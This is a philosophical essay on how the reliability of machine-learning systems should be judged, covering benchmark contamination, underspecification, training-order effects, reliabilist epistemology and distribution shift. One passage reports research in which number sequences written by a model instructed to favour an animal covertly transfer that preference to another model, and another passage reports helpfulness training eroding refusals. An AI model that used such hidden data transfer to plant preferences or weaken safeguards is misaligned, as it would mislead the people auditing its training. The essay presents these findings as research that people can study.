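A model's performance can also depend on the test because its training data included the test problems. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real programming problems. A model reads a description of a fault in public software and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. The original programmers' solutions are also public, so they can easily end up in training data.

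OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company looked for this contamination. It had one language model question three others, including two from competitors, for up to 15 turns about each problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original solution, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. One recited the fix with its line numbers when given only a task's identifying label. In another case, the hidden tests required a setting that the problem description never mentioned. The model's written reasoning included that setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

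Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30 per cent of a test's problems and can solve 70 per cent of problems it has never seen. Its expected score is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.79, nine points higher than its accuracy on new problems. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't rule out this gap, however long the test is, because the model isn't independent of the problems.

OpenAI also found errors in how the benchmark judged correctness. Software engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of its models had not consistently solved, and judged 59.4 per cent of them seriously flawed. Often the hidden tests rejected working solutions that were not written in one particular way. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems were therefore flawed, so a model that solved all the others would score about 83.6 per cent. The best models had already reached 80.9 per cent. At that level, a model that remembers the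 original solutions has an advantage over one that is only good at programming. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, after the best models' pass rate on its public problems had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

A defender of the output-based view can accept all of this. The model that scores 79 per cent is that reliable on a distribution made up of those 500 problems, and the mistake is to treat the score as a measure of its reliability on new ones. The defender can also point out that the audit discovered that the models had seen the answers by examining more of their outputs. But the auditors knew what to ask because they already suspected this, and the ordinary scores would not have revealed it.

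### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have long discussed a similar problem about theories. A theory accommodates an observation if a scientist used the observation to construct it, and predicts the observation if she did not. Many people think a successful prediction supports a theory more than accommodation does. *State of the field* discusses a scientist who pretends to have predicted data she had already gathered. The philosopher Michael Gardner compared such a lie to fabricating results. His comparison would be hard to understand if the data supported her theory equally well either way.

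Hitchcock and Sober suggest in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that accommodation is a bad method only when the scientist fails to guard against overfitting. Suppose a warden counts wrens for five weeks and gets 1, 1, 5, 5 and 9. A straight line that rises by two a week misses each count by about one. A curve with five adjustable numbers passes through all five counts. For the sixth week, the line gives about 10 wrens and the curve gives 41.

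The curve's perfect fit is no evidence for it, since a curve of that kind can fit any five counts. But if someone had written down the same curve before the warden started counting, five exact matches would be astonishing, and we would have to take the forecast of 41 seriously. The two cases differ only in whether the counts were used to produce the curve, and knowing this lets us judge whether its success could easily have been an artefact of the fitting.

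Hitchcock and Sober suggest that this information is useful because it bears on the risk of overfitting. If the warden had chosen the straight line because it was simple and fitted the counts fairly well, her use of the counts would matter much less. A test set serves the same purpose as a prediction, since researchers keep some of their data out of the model's construction to see whether the model succeeds there too. If contamination puts those data into the training set, success on them is accommodation rather than prediction, even if nobody intends to deceive.

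Data counts as predicted rather than accommodated if it didn't help to produce the theory, regardless of which came first. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, notes that the early literature often drew this distinction by time. That would be a mistake when testing a model, because a photograph from 1950 is a good test of a classifier built this year if it wasn't used to build the classifier.

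In machine learning, a close fit to the training data is also weaker evidence of overfitting than the wren example suggests. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses models that fit noisy training data exactly and still do well on new cases, which is surprising if one expects simpler models to generalise better. So a tester who knows only that a model fits its training data perfectly should not conclude that it will fail on new cases. She would learn more by testing it on a few thousand of them.

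### Equal scores from different networks

Two models can both pass a clean test on new cases and still differ in ways that matter. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on test cases like the training cases. Which one it produces may depend on arbitrary details.

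One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of b − 1/L, where b is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and L is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data can be used to estimate this difference, but not b and L separately. The rate is 0.2 if b = 0.3 and L = 10, and also if b = 0.7 and L = 2, so both versions fit the first weeks equally well. But by the standard formula, 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and under 5 per cent in the second. In their simulations, the starting value of L in the fitting procedure determined the forecast.

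D'Amour and colleagues found something similar in neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. Training starts from random settings, and a number called the random seed fixes these and other random choices. The researchers trained 50 image classifiers, changing only the seed, and then ran stress tests, which use unusual inputs to look for particular weaknesses. The table gives some of the results, in percentages.

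| Images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |

All the networks did worse on the altered images, some more than others. The spread of scores was 24 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a network's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on altered ones. Even on the ordinary test set, two networks typically gave different answers for about 16 per cent of the images. Their scores matched because they made about the same number of mistakes, though often on different images.

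Such differences can matter in medicine. The same researchers trained ten networks to detect an eye disease caused by diabetes, again varying only the random starting settings. For two of these networks, they measured how closely the predicted probabilities of disease matched its actual frequency. The results were nearly the same for four types of camera used in training, but clearly different for a fifth type not used in training.

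The only relevant difference between the networks' acquisition histories is the seed, and nobody can tell from two seeds which network will perform better on pixelated images. The tester has to run both networks on such images to find out. She can still learn from the history that the training procedure left this ability to chance, so a colleague's stress test of one network is weak evidence about another, even if both came from the same procedure.

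Chance may matter less in some larger systems. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. The predictions of models trained with different seeds first became more alike and then diverged. Later in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike again, but the smaller models' never did. Similar predictions don't guarantee that large models would also agree in a stress test.

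### Traces of training that ordinary tests miss

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) varied the training deliberately instead of relying on random seeds. They made six versions of one partly trained language model by training each on a further 500 million tokens, or pieces of text, from a different source, such as general web pages, mathematics, or discussions of harmful requests and unsafe replies. All six then went through the same training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Afterwards, they differed by no more than about one percentage point in general ability, instruction following and how often they refused.

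The researchers then trained every version further on the same pairs of better and worse answers to make the models more helpful. This also made them refuse fewer harmful requests. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points for the version whose earlier training had ended with web pages, and by 24.0 points for the version whose earlier training had ended with safety text. In another experiment, these two versions learned equally well to find the largest number that divides two others, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points for the web-page version and 6.1 points for the safety-text version.

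Training order mattered too. Two further versions were trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, but in opposite orders. On one set of harmful requests, the version trained on the safety text last lost 2.6 points, and the version trained on it first lost 12.7. A full list of each version's training text, without the order, would not have distinguished them.

These results come from small models, and the protection shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5 when the researchers added the same amount of text much later in training, where it made up a far smaller share of the total. The safety version also refused more harmless requests, so if correct behaviour means refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, it isn't clear that this version was more reliable overall. Still, Lu and colleagues show that models with nearly equal scores can respond differently to the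 same later training because their earlier training data differed.

Even a complete copy of the training data may not reveal what a model has learned from it. In subliminal learning, a language model instructed to love a particular animal writes sequences of numbers, and another model trained on those numbers comes to favour the same animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, kept only sequences made up entirely of numbers and separators, and trained each new model on 10,000 of them. Before this training, the model named wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. Afterwards, it named them in up to 50.4 per cent when its default instructions were placed before each question.

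The effect is fragile. It appeared when the researchers trained only a small add-on to the model and disappeared when they trained all of the model's settings. It also depended on the instructions. The model that named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers had the same instructions in training and testing. Without them in the test, the figure was only 12.9 per cent, so a tester who left them out could easily have missed the preference. With a different set of instructions, used in both training and testing, the figure was 97.9 per cent. These experiments mainly measure how often a model names an animal, so they don't establish that the models would match on ordinary tests. But they show that a tester may need to know which model wrote the training data as well as what the data contain.

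*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks whose outputs can be checked for every input. Each network takes the position of a point in a picture and returns its colour, so the picture shows all of the network's outputs. Visitors to a website had bred the first network over many generations by choosing pictures they liked, until it drew a skull. The researchers then trained the second network to copy the skull, and the two pictures are effectively identical. In the first network, the same parts help to draw both halves of the face, while the second draws them using a disorganised mix of parts. When the researchers changed single settings in the first network, the skull's mouth opened or an eye winked, but similar changes to the second only distorted the picture.

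The researchers suspect that such disorder makes large models worse at dealing with unfamiliar cases. The skull networks can't show this directly, because they have no unfamiliar cases. Their outputs match on every input, so they are equally reliable on any distribution of inputs. But they produce those outputs differently, so altering the networks has different effects.

### What a duplicate would inherit

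Exact duplicates help to show that the past matters in these experiments only through its effect on a system's present state. Suppose an electrical fault produced a perfect copy of the language model that was trained on safety text last. The copy would have no training history, but under the same further training it would keep as much of its refusal behavior as the original. Likewise, an accidental copy of the network that performs best on pixelated images would perform just as well on them.

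The same is true of the contaminated model that scores 79 per cent on the benchmark and solves 70 per cent of new problems. An accidental duplicate of it was never trained on the benchmark, so nobody could find the test problems in its training data. Its score is still nine points too high. A tester who knows what the original was trained on should expect this gap, but one who knows only that a fault produced the duplicate has no reason to, because a fault would produce such a gap only by an extraordinary coincidence.

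Both models solve about 70 per cent of new problems correctly. Their histories change what a tester can reasonably infer from a score of 79 per cent, but not their accuracy on new problems. The experiments therefore support using history as evidence of reliability, which an output-based view allows. Someone who thinks history is part of what makes a system reliable, or its outputs warranted, needs a different kind of argument, such as Burge's argument from the content of perception.

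## Reliabilist accounts of machine learning

A neural network labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia". The doctor who reads the label can't follow the calculation behind it, which involves millions of parameters with no obvious meaning. Philosophers call such a system opaque. They disagree about what could warrant the doctor's belief in the label, though several of their answers start from Goldman's reliabilism.

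We can compare these answers using an invented classifier that detects pneumonia from X-rays at several hospitals. It is right for 95 per cent of their 10,000 patients, but for only 70 per cent of the 1,000 patients over eighty, compared with 97.8 per cent of the other 9,000. Each X-ray has a marker in one corner that identifies the hospital. Pneumonia is far more common at Northside, a specialist chest hospital, than elsewhere, and the classifier has learned to treat the Northside marker as a sign of pneumonia, which none of the doctors knows.

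### Durán's reliability indicators

One proposal is to make the system transparent, for example with software that highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a label. Juan Durán objects in *Beyond transparency* that justifying an output by citing the functions that produced it is circular. That seems hasty, because looking inside this classifier might reveal the marker, which would be a good reason for caution. But he is right that a doctor who knows which features contributed to a label still doesn't know how often such labels are correct.

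On Durán's alternative, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. Reliability here covers how the algorithm would usually perform over an appropriate range of cases, not just its record so far. Since nobody can observe this directly, Durán describes "reliability indicators" to look for. An earlier version, developed with Nico Formanek, had four. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning* (2024), list them as verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful or unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Durán now groups a longer list into three types: technical performance, scientific practice and the social construction of reliability.

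| Indicator | Durán's type | What it is a fact about | Relation to the share of correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful collection of data and choice of design | Technical | Construction | Helps to cause it |
| Accuracy and error rates in validation | Technical | Output | Evidence of it |
| Performance on unfamiliar kinds of data | Technical | Output | Evidence of it |
| Past successes and failures of the same techniques | Technical | Use | Evidence of it |
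| Knowledge of the experts involved | Scientific | Construction and use | Helps to cause it, and evidence of it |
| Scientific concepts and theories built into the system | Scientific | Construction | Helps to cause it |
| Trials, replication and debate | Social | Output and use | Evidence of it |
| Acceptance by the relevant community | Social | Use | Evidence of it, if the community judges well |

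The last column goes beyond what Durán says. He calls the indicators "markers" of competence, which suggests they are evidence, but he also gives them a "reliability-conferring property", which suggests they help to make the algorithm reliable. His example of a microscope has the same ambiguity. He says its reliability comes from the laws of optics used to build it, the observer's knowledge and a scientific community able to accept or reject an observation. Good optics make the image sharper, while the community's acceptance only gives other people a reason to trust the image.

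Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one that mostly produces true outputs and that people have specified, coded and maintained using the reliability indicators. He could mean that the indicators are only evidence of reliability, or that they are part of what reliability is. The difference matters if an electrical fault produces an exact copy of a pneumonia classifier. The copy mostly produces true outputs, but nobody specified, coded or maintained it using the indicators. If the indicators are only evidence, the copy is as reliable as the original, and the doctor just lacks some of the usual evidence for this. If they are part of what reliability is, the copy is unreliable because of its past, even though it gives the same labels. The first reading is more plausible, because the indicators seem worth having only if they tend to accompany true outputs. But Durán would then have to give up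 his claim that technical performance and scientific practice are both necessary for reliability.

### High accuracy without scientific support

Durán asks for more than accuracy mainly because of a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. They trained it on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort people into criminals and non-criminals by their faces, and by Durán's account it was right about 95 per cent of the time. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that the earlier result was not due to overfitting. Durán still denies that the network's output could justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, which the network does not represent.

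An output-based theorist can reach the same verdict without requiring scientific support. About 40 per cent of the people in the photographs were convicted of crimes or wanted for them. Suppose the network is right about 95 per cent of criminals and 95 per cent of everyone else, and someone uses it in a town of 10,000 people where 100 are criminals. It labels 95 of the criminals and 495 other people "criminal", so only 16 per cent of the people with that label are criminals. The 95 per cent also measures how well the network matched police and court records, which are an imperfect guide to who has committed a crime.

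In another of Durán's cases, a network that predicted risks for patients with pneumonia rated those who also had asthma as low-risk. This was statistically accurate, but their outcomes reflected the different care they had received, and doctors assumed that the predictions were for patients who all got the same care. Durán concludes that technical performance and scientific practice aren't enough without social assessment. But the network's accuracy depends on what its output means, since it may be accurate as a forecast under existing care and dangerously wrong as a guide to who needs that care. Doctors' criticism was valuable because it exposed this difference, so the case also fits the view that the indicators are evidence.

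The pneumonia classifier would do well on some of Durán's indicators, since it is 95 per cent accurate. A radiologist on the development team might have told the engineers to crop out the marker, and a trial that reported results by age would have revealed the problem with older patients. Durán's list is a useful guide to what the hospitals should check, but it doesn't include a way to weigh good results on one indicator against bad results on another, and he admits he has no complete answer.

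Grote and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Two of the older indicators, successful use and expert trust, depend on the field having settled standards for judging the system, and machine learning can disrupt those standards. Judges, for example, disagree about how much weight to give an algorithm's estimate of risk. Computational reliabilism may therefore presuppose the understanding of these systems that it is supposed to provide.

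### Rare but serious errors

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argues that one sufficiently serious error can be a reason to stop considering a system reliable, even if its overall accuracy hardly changes. A classifier might, for example, label a woman's X-ray "clear" before she dies of pneumonia.

Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* replies that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. For example, a system called NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient as misusing drugs because it counted her pets' prescriptions as hers. Nobody had checked whether it could tell the two kinds of prescription apart. Durán thinks that if a serious error is only a random fault, we can attribute it to bad luck and keep our view of the system's reliability. To find out whether it is random, he suggests running the system again under similar conditions.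 If it makes the same error, the fault is probably systematic.

This test doesn't work well for a trained classifier, which normally gives the same label each time it processes the same image. Nearly all its mistakes will recur, including those we should expect from any system that is right 95 per cent of the time. Running it again on the same image can rule out a temporary hardware fault, but trying it on other patients like the woman who died would be more informative. If she was over eighty, this would show that the classifier gives the wrong label for 30 per cent of people her age.

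Humphreys is right that the severity of errors matters, but it isn't clear that severity affects reliability. A fatal mistake and a harmless one lower the share of correct outputs equally. A hospital that stops using the classifier after a death may sensibly judge that some errors are too harmful to risk, without changing its estimate of how often the classifier is right.

### Moral justification for using a model

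Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, draw a related distinction between believing an output and acting on it. They think that people who rely on opaque models are implicitly reliabilists, and that reliability can justify their beliefs. But some decisions also need moral justification. A prisoner whose sentence is longer because of a risk score can't tell the model about extenuating circumstances. Smart and colleagues argue that people must be able to challenge such decisions, that new reasons must be able to overturn them, and that someone must be accountable for them. High accuracy doesn't guarantee any of this, so they recommend a "wrapper" of human procedures around the model.

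They go further and claim that justification for moral knowledge can't be reliabilist, but their argument doesn't need this claim. Even if a doctor has warrant to believe that a patient's lungs are clear, the hospital may still wrong the patient by sending him home with no way to ask for a second opinion. The main problem is the lack of any appeal, rather than opacity. A simple scoring rule that everyone understands would be just as objectionable if nobody could appeal against it, and an opaque classifier would be less objectionable if any patient could ask a radiologist to look again.

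In this example, patients over eighty are a tenth of the total but account for 300 of the 500 errors. We can't tell from the overall figure of 95 per cent whether it is fair to use the classifier on them. A hospital could make a better case for using it if a radiologist read all of these patients' X-rays, and an appeals procedure might also reveal errors the doctors had missed.

The system's past also matters for accountability, though not for measuring accuracy. Smart and colleagues want people to be able to hold both designers and users responsible. If an electrical fault had produced the classifier, nobody would be responsible for its use of the marker, but the hospital would still be responsible for relying on the classifier.

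### Reliable for which patients?

The doctor still needs to know which figure applies to her patient. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman argues that reliability should be measured over a fairly small range of cases. He imagines someone who can't see a picture but believes it contains a dog because a program outputs "dog". The program may be more than 90 per cent accurate on its test set, but it would do very badly over all possible images, most of which are meaningless static. Such programs can also fail on realistic images. In one experiment, a program misclassified 97 per cent of the possible poses of familiar vehicles, and labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough. Buijsman thinks people can sometimes get justified beliefs from such a program, but hardly anyone could if all these images counted.

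A reliabilist might try to solve this by distinguishing narrower types of process, but that would bring back the generality problem. Buijsman points out that the user does the same thing every time, reading the output and believing it. All these cases therefore belong to one type on psychological accounts such as Lyons's. He keeps this broad type but measures its reliability only over cases where the inputs are similar to the actual one and the program gives, or should give, a similar output.

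Buijsman's main example is a program that classifies gender from photographs of faces. Such programs have been about 99 per cent accurate for white men and as low as 65.3 per cent for the group with the worst results. On his account, a user can be justified in believing the output for a white man's face but not for a face from that group, even if the user knows nothing about the difference in accuracy.

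For the pneumonia classifier, the relevant accuracy is then about 97.8 per cent for a patient of fifty and 70 per cent for one of eighty-five. Restricting the cases to similar outputs can change the result again. Suppose that 200 of the patients over eighty have pneumonia, and that the classifier detects 100 of them but also wrongly labels 200 healthy patients "pneumonia". It is still right about 700 of the 1,000 patients over eighty, but it is right about only 100 of the 400 for whom it gives or should give the label "pneumonia". A doctor who sees that label for a patient of eighty-five has very little warrant for believing it, although the classifier is 95 per cent accurate overall.

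It is less clear how far to narrow the group. The patient is also a woman, has an old scar on one lung and is at Northside, and each of these facts could define a smaller group. Buijsman says that the range of cases must be reasonably large and that we mustn't choose it by looking at where the system succeeds. Otherwise, someone who always adds numbers when asked to multiply them would count as reliable for 2 × 2. These limits are sensible but still allow many different answers.

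A system can also be reliable by luck. In an example from David Henderson and Terence Horgan, Fortuna has seen only one barn, which was yellow, and now believes that every yellow building is a barn. She happens to be in an area where every yellow building is a barn and every other building that looks like a barn is a fake. Whenever she identifies a barn there by its color, she is right, but her beliefs seem unjustified. Buijsman therefore requires reliability to be non-accidental, and suggests that training can make it so. For example, if a program was trained mostly on white men's faces, its success on such faces is not an accident.

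Training still doesn't determine the range of conditions in which to measure reliability. Buijsman finds Graham's appeal to normal conditions hard to apply to machine learning, because a training set can leave out ordinary cases, such as a stop sign with tape on it. The designers' intentions don't determine the range either, because they can be too ambitious or too modest. GPT-3, for instance, turned out to be useful for tasks its makers hadn't expected. So on Buijsman's account, history helps to exclude luck, while the present case determines where to measure reliability.

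This makes the accidental copy of the classifier hard to judge, because it has no training to make its accuracy non-accidental. One could reply that its accuracy isn't accidental in the relevant sense, because the copy responds to what is in the lungs, whereas Fortuna doesn't respond to what makes a building a barn. Buijsman leaves a full account of non-accidental reliability for later work, so his view doesn't settle the matter.

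### The right answer for the right reason

Grote and colleagues classify Durán's view as a socio-technical account because it includes the people and institutions around a model. They discuss Buijsman alongside Jonathan Vandenburgh under the heading of robustness. Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as the relative stability of one thing under specific changes to another. For example, one could ask whether the classifier's accuracy would stay stable if someone changed the hospital marker.

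Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that users should trust a model only if they are in a position to *know* that its outputs are correct. For him, trusting a model means treating its output as enough for belief, without further inquiry. His main example is a model that detects Covid-19 in X-rays. The images of patients with and without the disease come from different collections, which differ in how much space they show above the patients' shoulders. The model uses this difference, so it does very well on the original images and less well on new ones.

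Vandenburgh thinks such a model might not provide knowledge even if it were reliable in practice. He compares this to a court case about a bus crash, in which the only evidence against the Blue Bus company is that it runs 80 per cent of the buses in the city. The company probably caused the crash, but the court doesn't know this, because the evidence concerns buses in general and not this crash. Similarly, a classifier that always outputs "clear" is 98 per cent accurate for a disease that affects 2 per cent of patients, but nobody could use it to find out whether a particular patient is ill.

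He explains what is missing in terms of safety. A belief is safe if it is true in all similar situations in which the person would hold it. For a belief based on a model, these are the similar situations in which the model gives the same output.

Suppose the pneumonia classifier scores the lungs from 0 to 1, adds 0.3 if the Northside marker is present, and outputs "pneumonia" if the total is above 0.5. Two Northside patients, Ella and Tom, both have pneumonia:

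- Ella's lungs score 0.9, for a total of 1.2. Without pneumonia they would have scored about 0.1, and the total of 0.4 would have produced the label "clear". The belief that she has pneumonia is safe.
- Tom's lungs score only 0.3, for a total of 0.6. Many Northside patients with old scars and no pneumonia get the same score and the same label. The belief that he has pneumonia is true but unsafe.

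The doctor can therefore know that Ella has pneumonia, but not that Tom does, at least if she relies only on the classifier. So using the marker doesn't always prevent knowledge, and Vandenburgh accepts this. He describes a simple model that includes an irrelevant variable in its calculations but always gives the correct output. He concludes that evidence of an irrelevant feature is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that the model is unsafe.

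It is also debatable whether the marker is irrelevant, since pneumonia is more common at Northside and a good radiologist would take that into account when looking at a faint shadow. But a doctor who doesn't know that the classifier uses the marker may count that fact twice. Suppose 60 per cent of Northside's patients have pneumonia, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and a faint shadow doubles those odds to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. If the classifier reports 75 per cent and the doctor thinks this comes from the lungs alone, she may multiply the odds by 1.5 again and get 4.5 to 1, or 82 per cent.

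Knowledge is also a demanding standard for medical treatment. A doctor who thinks it 75 per cent likely that Tom has pneumonia may be right to give him antibiotics at once. Vandenburgh can allow this, because the doctor would be acting on a probability and not trusting the classifier in Vandenburgh's sense of the word. But then the classifier can be useful to the doctor even when it doesn't give her knowledge.

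An accidental copy would do just as well on Vandenburgh's condition, since it would give the same labels in all the same situations. Vandenburgh asks what would happen in similar situations in which the same algorithm gives the same output. This keeps the file fixed, so safety depends on how the file works now, not on how it came to exist. That answers the possible objection that beliefs based on the copy could easily have been false because a slightly different electrical fault would have produced a useless file.

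### Advice that nobody can check

All these accounts are harder to apply to a language model's advice. A doctor can eventually find out whether a patient had pneumonia, but there may be no way to find out whether a manager should have accepted a recommendation to close an office. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) deals with recommendations that nobody can compare with the truth. It treats the warrant for relying on them as not directly observable, and proposes a "reliance certificate" based on the model's behaviour. The same recommendation can fall into different categories if it comes from different models, so the certificate assesses the advice together with the system that produced it.

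A reliabilist would want to know whether recommendations with better certificates are more often correct. Researchers could test this on questions with known answers, but they would have to assume the result also holds for questions whose answers nobody can check.

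## The same system in a changed environment

When a warden moves the camera from the garden feeder to the wood, the bird classifier's reliability falls from 0.92 to 0.63, although its settings stay the same. Researchers call this a distribution shift: the system's inputs now differ from those it was trained or tested on. The accidental twin has identical settings, so its reliability falls by the same amount. A shift can change which inputs turn up or which answers are correct.

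### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an input, such as a photograph, and y the correct answer for it. The probability of meeting x and y together is

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y),

where P(y | x) is the probability that y is the correct answer given the input x, and P(x | y) is the probability of the input x given that y is the correct answer. The earlier formula for R assumed that each input has a single correct answer. More generally, R is the probability that s(x) = y for a case drawn from P(x, y).

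*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), on the theory of deep learning, classifies shifts by which of these parts changes.

| Shift | What stays the same | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(y given x) | P(x) | More photographs are dark in the wood, but any given photograph still shows the same species |
| Label shift | P(x given y) | P(y) | A disease becomes rarer, but the people who have it show the same symptoms as before |
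| Concept shift | Nothing in particular | P(y given x) | A spam filter gets a new user, who regards as spam the newsletters that the old user wanted |

The categories overlap. When a disease becomes rarer, a cough is weaker evidence of it, so P(y | x) changes too. Label shift is still worth naming separately, because a doctor who knows that only the frequency of the disease has changed can calculate what a cough now indicates. Under covariate shift, a warden can calculate the classifier's new overall accuracy by weighting its accuracy on each kind of photograph by that kind's new frequency, which is how we got the figure of 0.63. This works only for kinds of photograph that someone has tested. If owls live in the wood but never visit the feeder, the old results include no accuracy for owls.

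### A test that keeps its accuracy

Suppose a test gives a positive result for 90 per cent of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and a negative result for 90 per cent of those who don't (its specificity). A clinic uses it on 10,000 people, half of whom have the disease, and later on another 10,000, 5 per cent of whom have it.

| | 50 per cent have the disease | 5 per cent have the disease |
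|---|---|---|
| Correct positive results | 4,500 | 450 |
| False positive results | 500 | 950 |
| Correct negative results | 4,500 | 8,550 |
| False negative results | 500 | 50 |
| Share of all results that are correct | 90% | 90% |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 90% | 32% |
| Share of negative results that are correct | 90% | 99.4% |

The test is as accurate as before, but a positive result is now more likely to be wrong than right. False positives come from healthy people, whose number has nearly doubled, while the number of people with the condition has fallen by nine tenths. Overall accuracy stays at 90 per cent only because the sensitivity and specificity are equal. With a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 85 per cent, it would have fallen to 85.5 per cent.

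A system can therefore be reliable while one kind of output from it is not. If a doctor believes that her patient is ill because the test reads "positive", her belief is of a kind that is right 32 per cent of the time, and the accuracy of the negative results does not support it. Buijsman's proposal to count only cases with similar outputs gives the lower figure, as does Burge's requirement, which concerns beliefs with a particular content. A change in frequency can also improve accuracy, as it did for the rabbit's alarm on the island full of foxes.

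Smart and colleagues warn that a change in how often each label occurs can make even the best classifiers less accurate. The clinic's problem is harder to detect, because the overall accuracy of its test does not change.

### A limit on the error in a new environment

Can anyone tell in advance how badly a system will do somewhere new? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit for systems that choose between two answers. They call the old environment the source, S, and the new one the target, T. Let H be a set of possible rules for choosing an answer, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the shares of cases that a rule h gets wrong in each environment. Then, for every rule in H,

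ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ.

The divergence, d, measures how much the inputs differ between S and T. Half of d is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree in S and how often they disagree in T. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, ε_S + ε_T, that any single rule in H can achieve.

The proof compares h with that best rule, h*. In the new environment, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher than in the old environment, where they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding the error rate of h* in the new environment, ½d, and the error rates of h and h* in the old environment gives the bound.

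Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 5 per cent of the old user's email. The rate at which any two candidate rules disagree differs by at most 10 percentage points between the two users' email, and the best single rule would misclassify 1 per cent of the old user's email and 3 per cent of the new user's. The filter's error for the new user is then at most 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.19. The actual error may be much lower, since the bound allows for the worst case.

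Allowing for sample size, a researcher can estimate the first term from the old user's labelled email and the second by comparing unlabelled email from both users. But λ includes the error of h* on the new user's email, which the researcher can't measure without knowing which of her messages are spam.

Suppose both users get the same mix of email, so d = 0. Newsletters make up 30 per cent of it. The old user wants them, but the new user thinks they are spam. Any rule must be wrong about each newsletter for one of the two users, so λ is at least 0.30. If some rule handles all their other email correctly, λ is exactly 0.30 and the bound is 0.35. The filter's error for the new user reaches 0.35 if its original errors were all on other messages, because it now gets those and every newsletter wrong. If the users had agreed about everything, its error would have stayed at 0.05. The unlabelled email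 would be the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

Ben-David and colleagues think that users generally agree about what is spam, which makes it reasonable to assume that λ is small, but this is still an assumption. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that no method can cope with arbitrary shifts, so every forecast depends on some assumption about what will stay the same. The new user could do without the bound, and so without the assumption about λ, by labelling 200 randomly chosen messages. By the calculation used for the feeder photographs, this would usually show the filter's accuracy to within about ten points.

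The bound applies to every rule in H, however it was produced. The "source" can be any environment in which someone has measured the filter's error, even if the filter wasn't trained there, so a file produced by an electrical fault gets the same guarantee as a trained one.

### When old accuracy predicts new accuracy

Models that are more accurate in one environment are often more accurate in another. Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line, because plotting the models' accuracies in the two environments gives roughly a rising line. The pattern helps people choose between models, but it doesn't show how far the chosen model's accuracy will fall. Mahbub and Biswas (2026) note in *STAMP* that using the line to predict accuracy requires labelled cases from the new environment.

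One study examined 44 models that look for disease in chest X-rays. It measured the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a condition than to one without it, averaged over conditions. The models' results on the original collection of X-rays correlated with their results on three outside collections at 0.80, 0.79 and 0.83, but at only 0.45 with their results on a fourth, which covers only pneumonia. These figures also don't show how many positive results would be false in a clinic. Because the measure compares one ill patient with one healthy patient, it stays the same when the disease becomes rarer, even if most positive results are then false.

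Mahbub and Biswas propose another predictor, which uses pairs of old X-rays. They take the average squared difference between a model's outputs for two X-rays of the same patient, divide it by the average for two different patients, and subtract the result from one. A high score means the model's outputs depend more on the patient than on incidental features of the image. On the first three outside collections, this score tracked the models' results about as well as their original accuracy did. The score needs no data from the new environment, but Mahbub and Biswas acknowledge that it can fail if P(y | x) changes.

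A strong correlation between models' accuracy on old and new data can also conceal failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across all the new images, the correlation was 0.86. But they found a subset of 55,000 images, about 77 per cent of the total, on which it was −0.60, so models that were more accurate on the old images tended to be less accurate on these.

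A model that was more accurate in the old environment can also be more accurate overall in the new one, even if it does worse on most of the new images. Suppose model A was more accurate than model B in the old environment, and both are then tested on 100 new images. On 77 of them, A gets 50 right and B gets 52. On the other 23, A gets 22 right and B gets 10. A gets more right overall, 72 to 62, although it does slightly worse on the larger group.

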